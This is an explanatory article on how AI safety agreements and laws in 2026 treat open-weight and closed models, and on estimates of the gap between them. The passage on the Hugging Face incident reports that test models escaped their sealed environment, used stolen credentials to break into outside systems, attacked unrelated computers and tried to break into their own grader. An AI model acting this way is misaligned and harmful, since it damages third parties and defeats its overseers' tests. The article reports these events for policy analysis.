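# Open-weight and closed AI models in safety agreements among developers

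## What are open-weight models, and what are developers being asked to agree?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model, and they encode nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a licensed host's. In 2026 the leading closed laboratories began to propose safety commitments to one another, some of them meant to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Many developers of open-weight models have signed no such commitments, and people disagree about whether they should accept the same terms, stricter ones or lighter ones.

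Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. Newspapers often call models like Kimi K3 "open source", but that term has a narrower meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, extended it to AI in 2024. Its definition requires developers to release the code and weights, with enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent model. Few well-known open-weight models would meet this definition. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, are a standard example of ones that do, and they come with their training data. The difference matters fairly little for safety, because running or altering a model requires its weights but not its training data.

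The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Anthropic's Mythos models are an example. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sceptical of the company. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *ModelTalk*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, that nobody can measure the frontier. That would be a problem for any agreement whose duties begin at the frontier.

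### What a download allows

A customer of a closed model sends a request over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. The company can screen the request and the answer, keep a record of both, and close the customer's account. It can also change the model or withdraw it. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while the company complied with US export controls.

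A user of an open-weight model starts by copying the files to a machine of their own or to a rented server. (The largest models need a rack of specialised chips, so rather fewer people can run them than can download them.) Free software loads the weights, and from then on the user can:

- run the model without an internet connection, with nobody else seeing the requests;
- leave out whatever filters the developer's own service puts around the model;
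- train it further on chosen examples ("fine-tuning"), at a small fraction of the cost of the original training, and so weaken or remove refusals that the developer had trained in;
- read the model's internal calculations, which a service normally hides;
- pass on a copy, altered or unaltered.

Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but it runs on the company's machines and under its rules, and the customer never receives the resulting weights. A licence can forbid certain uses of a downloaded model without physically preventing them. A developer who regrets a release can take the files off its page but can't recall copies already made.

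### How the question arose in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public library of open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model in a sealed environment. According to Nolan, the models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test it was scoring them on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, METR found that the agents had also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded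 them. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

Both models involved were closed, and OpenAI had never meant to release the more capable one. The event that prompted the talk of agreements was therefore a failure of testing inside a closed laboratory and did not involve published weights. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the research model, a remedy that was available only because nobody else had a copy.

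On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want common tools because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory believes it can slow down alone. Thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text and a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Staff of xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, were missing from the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said it hoped to work on such tools with other laboratories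 and "the open-source community".

The signatories agree less than the list of names might suggest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers the personal comments some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

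### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the statement, and on 12 September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was by then helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended) would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his own and rests on no published calculation. There is some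 outside support for the first reason. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training models and making technical progress, but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

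His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators can then check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI followed. The signatories of a voluntary White House accord have since endorsed something similar. thezvi complains that in practice the companies have withheld some of the promised access to protect trade secrets.

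The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so this step needs the government's help. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. Amodei imagines four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. At one level, both countries would limit self-improvement. The New Indian Express points out that this would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which satellites can count, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

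Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk also responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself under a plan written by the head of the company that is winning.

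Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, goes some way to meet that objection, since it is a proposal for law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and the Greek account in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) give the substance:

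1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess a model's dangers before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators. The first step of September would become a legal duty.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more powerful model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.
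5. Pacing. The law would allow a block on training or deployment when capabilities pass set thresholds and safeguards have not improved to match.

Individual states could go further, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei continues to reject a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks this is far too little.

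Anthropic has meanwhile taken some measures alone. It delayed the start of pre-training (the first and longest phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Some headlines, including Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described this instead as a delay to the model's release. The company also adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

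Tech Trenches raises fair doubts about how much this is worth. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and the company itself decides what counts. The blog still believes there was a real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Outsiders have to take the rest on trust until an evaluator with real access can check the schedule, which is the reason Amodei gives for putting embedded evaluators first.

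### Three kinds of commitment

These proposals combine safety practices, limits on release and limits on the pace of development. Separating them is useful because publishing a model's weights affects each one differently.

Safety practices include risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, monitoring for misuse and protecting the weights. Before release, an open-weight developer can do nearly all of this as well as a closed one. After release, a closed developer that finds a dangerous flaw can still add a filter or watch for suspicious accounts, but an open-weight developer can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. It therefore has to establish that the model is safe before release, and its testers have to try the model with the refusals removed, since some user will remove them. The duty to guard the weights against theft, which was part of the reason Anthropic gave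 up six weeks, mostly doesn't apply when the developer intends to give them away. However, any competent outsider can examine a published model without asking permission, an advantage that 235 companies claimed for open weights in a July letter described in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

A closed developer facing limits on release can restrict access to a model or delay it, though it loses time and income. OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei estimates that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. An open-weight developer can hardly limit a release in this way, because anyone who receives the weights can pass them on to everybody else. It can still sell access through a service instead of publishing the weights, but that makes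 it a closed developer for that model.

Limits on pace apply to training and to the use of models inside the company, before anyone decides about publication, but openness can still undermine the waiting period. Suppose a developer finishes a model more capable than any other, publishes the weights the same day, and then waits 90 days before using it for research. In the meantime, every other laboratory can use the model to help develop its own next one. To have its intended effect, the wait would have to delay publication too. This is much less of a problem for a model well behind the frontier, since the developer's rivals already have something better.

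Amodei relies on that difference in an undated exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would modulate the very best models but not those catching up, which "helps challengers, including open-weights". He also favours testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. As evidence that regulation need not favour large firms, he points to California's law SB 53, which exempts companies below a certain size.

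A developer's duties could depend on whether it publishes the weights, on what the model can do, or on who built it. Amodei's position combines all three, and the dispute over open-weight models is largely about which should govern. A rule based on publication is easy to check, but it would burden the developer of a small open model that nobody fears and miss the two closed models that entered Hugging Face. A rule based on capability would cover those two, but it needs a measurement that people accept, and it would treat a model whose filters stay in place like one whose filters any user can remove. Exempting small companies would spare those least able to afford auditors, but it might overlook a small company with a dangerous model. Under a combined approach like Amodei's, an open-weight developer's obligations would grow as its models approached the frontier.

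## Which agreements and laws reach open-weight developers?

Voluntary agreements bind only the companies that accept them, while laws bind every developer whose model meets the legal criteria. Almost none of these agreements and laws exclude a developer for publishing its weights. Open-weight developers mostly escape them because many are Chinese and because they often train with less computing power than the thresholds in the American laws.

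### Two pledges from 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul held by the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

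Several of the signatories were known for open weights, including Meta, Mistral of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Nvidia was among the four companies that signed later. The text has no separate terms for open-weight models, and its provision on protecting weights covers "unreleased" ones.

The signatories' next steps varied considerably. Meta published a framework that covered its open releases. It said it would hold back a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the danger, and stop developing one it rated "critical". Google and Nvidia published frameworks too. METR's review of such policies at the end of 2025 listed twelve companies that had one, but not Mistral or Zhipu. Samsung and Inflection, which weren't known for open-weight models, were also missing, so openness doesn't explain who kept the promise,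 and no company faced a penalty for breaking it.

China's AI industry made its own pledge in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. Seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety practices and support research on frontier risks. The pledge is vaguer than the Seoul pledge about when a company should refuse to release a model. It applied equally to DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its strongest models, and to Baidu, whose main models were closed at the time.

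### The White House Accord

The most prominent agreement of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Meta did more than any other American firm to popularise open-weight models, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea for the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft.

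Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
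4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

No court can enforce any of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the document and argued that every signatory already met its terms. It also complained that there were no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. A company that misses a date risks only embarrassment.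 Amodei, who signed, was calling for legal guardrails two months later, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord, and the reproduced text does not mention open weights. The commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but the text does not define a frontier model. The wording still fits closed models better. If Meta or Nvidia published the weights of a frontier model, it could not monitor the downloaded copies, and an auditor would have to decide whether monitoring the company's own hosted version satisfied the first layer.

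AI Central raises a different concern. Under the accord, its measures might one day become law, and according to the newsletter, open-weight developers would then have to build compliance systems that the signatories already have. This concern is reasonable for a small laboratory but less convincing for Alibaba or Xiaomi, which are large listed companies with their own boards and auditors. The cost of compliance depends mainly on a developer's size, and a small closed laboratory would face it too.

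### Being outside and being open

People often say that voluntary agreements exclude open-weight developers. The table sorts some well-known developers by whether they signed the accord and whether they have published weights for any of their language models.

| | Has published some weights | Keeps its main language models closed |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic |
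| Outsider | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Mistral, Microsoft | Amazon |

Five of the six signatories have published weights, so the description of signatories as closed is wrong about the companies, but it is much closer to the truth about their best models. Google gives away its Gemma models but sells access to the stronger Gemini, and OpenAI, xAI and, lately, Meta also keep their strongest models closed. Nvidia is the only signatory that publishes its leading language models. Among the non-signatories in the lower left cell, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi regularly publish their best work, although Alibaba and Mistral hold some models back to sell. Companies that did not sign therefore publish most of the strongest weights a rival could download.

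Nationality explains this at least as well as openness does. All six signatories are American, and five of the seven developers in the lower left cell are Chinese. An American president who gathered American executives at the White House would have ended up with much the same list whatever the companies thought about open weights. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories either, for reasons with no obvious connection to publishing models.

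Which developers count as signatories also depends on the agreement. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese pledge. Z.ai has accepted two of the three agreements while publishing the weights of its main models. Openness evidently doesn't prevent a developer from signing, at least when the promises are as loose as these.

### The exemption from American tests

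The US government also runs a voluntary testing programme, which Trump ordered in June 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. According to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, companies may submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and the programme includes classified benchmarks. The detailed framework stayed private through the summer. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it, saying Congress needed to see it before writing its own laws.

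On 4 August officials told leading American AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's story as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The story refers first to Chinese open-weight models and later to open-weight models in general, so it is unclear whether Meta's and Nvidia's are also exempt.

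The White House has given no official reason, and its spokespeople had no immediate comment, according to a longer version of the story at NDTV Profit. Bloomberg reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth". It also reported that Huang and other executives had been arguing against curbs on open weights, and that Trump was due to meet Xi in less than two months. Any of these might have influenced the decision, but the story does not establish that any did.

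Washington was still wary of Chinese models despite the exemption. Around the same time, the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same report describes Anthropic and OpenAI lobbying privately for restrictions, even though OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Both companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese models, so their safety arguments call for some caution, but not dismissal.

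The exemption probably changes less than the headlines suggested. The programme was voluntary, so a Chinese developer could have ignored it anyway. American officials can also test published weights, as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But the government gives up the chance to examine models before their weights are published. Bloomberg called the decision a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

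### What triggers a legal duty

Developers can't opt out of laws as they can with voluntary agreements. The main laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough proxy for the model's capability.

| Law | Status | Where duties begin | Terms for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Any general-purpose model, with more duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Partial exemption, which ends at systemic risk |
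| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | No exemption; publishing weights can trigger a new report |

Under the EU Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence need not provide the documentation, but the other two duties remain. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to get special permission,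 as the licences of Meta's Llama models do.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if it considers the model capable enough. Of these laws, this one comes closest to the combined approach Amodei prefers, because releasing the weights reduces a developer's obligations only while the model is fairly weak.

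The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. The code sensibly ends a signatory's duty to guard a model's weights once it has made them public. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

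California's SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, set a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those also above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would also have covered some models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. Distillation lets a developer gain capability with much less compute, so a rule that counts only computing operations tends to miss distilled models.

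### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The federal bill has the same compute threshold as California and three tiers of developer. Any developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously.

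These obligations depend on compute and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as depending on what a system can do. Once the obligations apply, the risks a developer has to assess are about capability. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin of Florida praises the spending test because it exempts smaller innovators. It could also exempt an open-weight developer that builds a powerful model on a small budget.

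The bill takes account of open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for copying and modification, which covers offering its weights for download. Publishing the weights of a previously closed model would count as a substantial modification if the change required a new risk assessment, and the developer would then have to submit a new report. Developers would have to protect only nonpublic weights from theft. An earlier Senate proposal was stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, openly or otherwise, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

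Compute lines may miss many of the open-weight models that worry people. The usual estimate multiplies six by the number of weights active on each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer models are surely larger. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot could use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's previous generation, together they would pass the European threshold in about two weeks and the American one in nearly five months. Moonshot has other chips, and nobody outside the company knows how it divides them, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests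 that a model could compete with the leading American models and still fall below the threshold in American law.

The bill would make this harder to correct. The new official in charge could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Congress would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds.

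The bill is not yet final. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists the California and New York laws among those whose functions the bill would take over from the states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan began reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, after the Democrats won both houses in November. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and displace only the weaker state laws, so stricter state rules on open-weight models could remain in force.

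### Foreign developers and files already online

As written, all four laws can apply to a foreign developer. The EU Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and under the Commission's guidelines a public download page counts as doing so. A non-European developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU even if the model is open. Some companies try to avoid coverage through their licence terms. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's definition of a developer has no location test, so a court would have to decide how broadly the law applies.

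The federal bill would apply to entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that offers its weights to Americans. But AI spending counts towards the higher tiers only if it also takes place in such commerce, and a developer could argue that its spending on salaries and electricity inside China does not qualify. It might then have to file the basic reports but not undergo the audit.

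Enforcement depends on whether the developer has assets or business in the regulator's jurisdiction. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alibaba and Xiaomi do business in Europe, so they would have to take such a fine seriously. A laboratory could ignore regulators in a place where it has no office, bank account or paying customers, but it would give up any hope of selling there later.

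These laws have limited reach over open-weight models that are already online. California requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, as the federal bill would, so the requirement does not cover models released before the law took effect. A large developer's safety framework would still have to cover its older frontier models. In Europe, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can then demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

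The FRONTIER Act has the strongest power of these measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, then continue for renewable 90-day periods. It would also cover some altered versions, such as a compressed copy or a merger with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's weights or outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. But the power applies only to models above the compute threshold, and American courts have little authority over a laboratory in Beijing. They have more over American companies such as Hugging Face, which distributes model files, and Microsoft and Google, which The Decoder reports sell access to open models through their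 own services. Pressure on these companies would make a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run.

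## How far do open-weight models trail the closed frontier?

In the second half of 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimate depends on which tests the researcher uses and how strictly they define catching up.

### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers score many models on the same tests, take an open model's score, look up when a closed model first reached it, and count the time between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a formula:

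gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. Kimi K2.6 trailed it by 153 days, or about five months.

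A lag measured this way grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Epoch averaged it over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch also resampled the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag was four months by this generous standard, and six months when Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher.

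A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the highest score in the table rose from 157.73 to 159.35. Kimi's gap to the top score grew from about 6 points to nearly 8, while its lag grew by only three days. Epoch put the average gap for the period at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

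### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The British and American governments run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares two Chinese models with older closed ones on hacking tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examines one of those models across several fields. CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's more recent results.

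| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | Tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
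| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, by the release dates of the models it matched | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a trend, because almost every row uses different tests. Even Epoch's two estimates are hard to compare, because the three-month lag is an average over nearly three years and the four-month lag is an average over five months.

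AISI tested the models' hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. In simulated company networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never led the field in hacking, so on this test it was further behind than AISI's headline range suggests. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. It warned that the new results support no conclusions about other abilities. They also don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

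According to Hindustan Times, Amodei gave a vaguer estimate in the summer of 2026, writing that distillation can bring Chinese models "to within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with it.

The most recent scores suggest that the lag is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points and the best Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In June the best closed model led the best open one by 9 points, according to yaroslavvb's figures from the same index. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, so some of the increase to 18 points is probably an artefact. The article's forecast of a lag of up to nine months assumes that the closed laboratories succeed in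 curbing distillation.

### Open against closed, and Chinese against American

Most of these estimates compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they mix the gap between open and closed models with the gap between the two countries. Epoch's table helps to separate them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.79, on 5 August 2025, and two days later released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.00. That gap reflects one American company's choice to give away a weaker model than the one it sold. In China the difference between open and closed models can be very small. On the day Moonshot published the open-weight Kimi K2.6, Alibaba previewed the closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores slightly lower than Kimi, at 150.16.

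ChinaTalk cites an Epoch finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, which is longer than Epoch's estimate of four months for open models. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so China as a whole can't be further behind than those models are, and the difference between the two estimates must come from the method and the period.

An agreement may need both figures. The open-weight lag shows how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a given capability. The national lag matters more to Amodei's plan, because he thinks American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

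### What the estimates miss

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but closed laboratories often use their best models internally for months beforehand, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A personal estimate published in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Epoch AI also acknowledges the problem, since its index includes only models with enough public test results.

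Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, whose questions and answers are often online. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host may run a model badly.

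CAISI avoided that problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81.0. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 to GPT-5.5's 78.0. Z.ai had ranked its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning for public tests may explain part of the discrepancy. PortBench is also harder, and a hard test separates strong models more clearly than one on which most of them score highly.

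### Kimi K3

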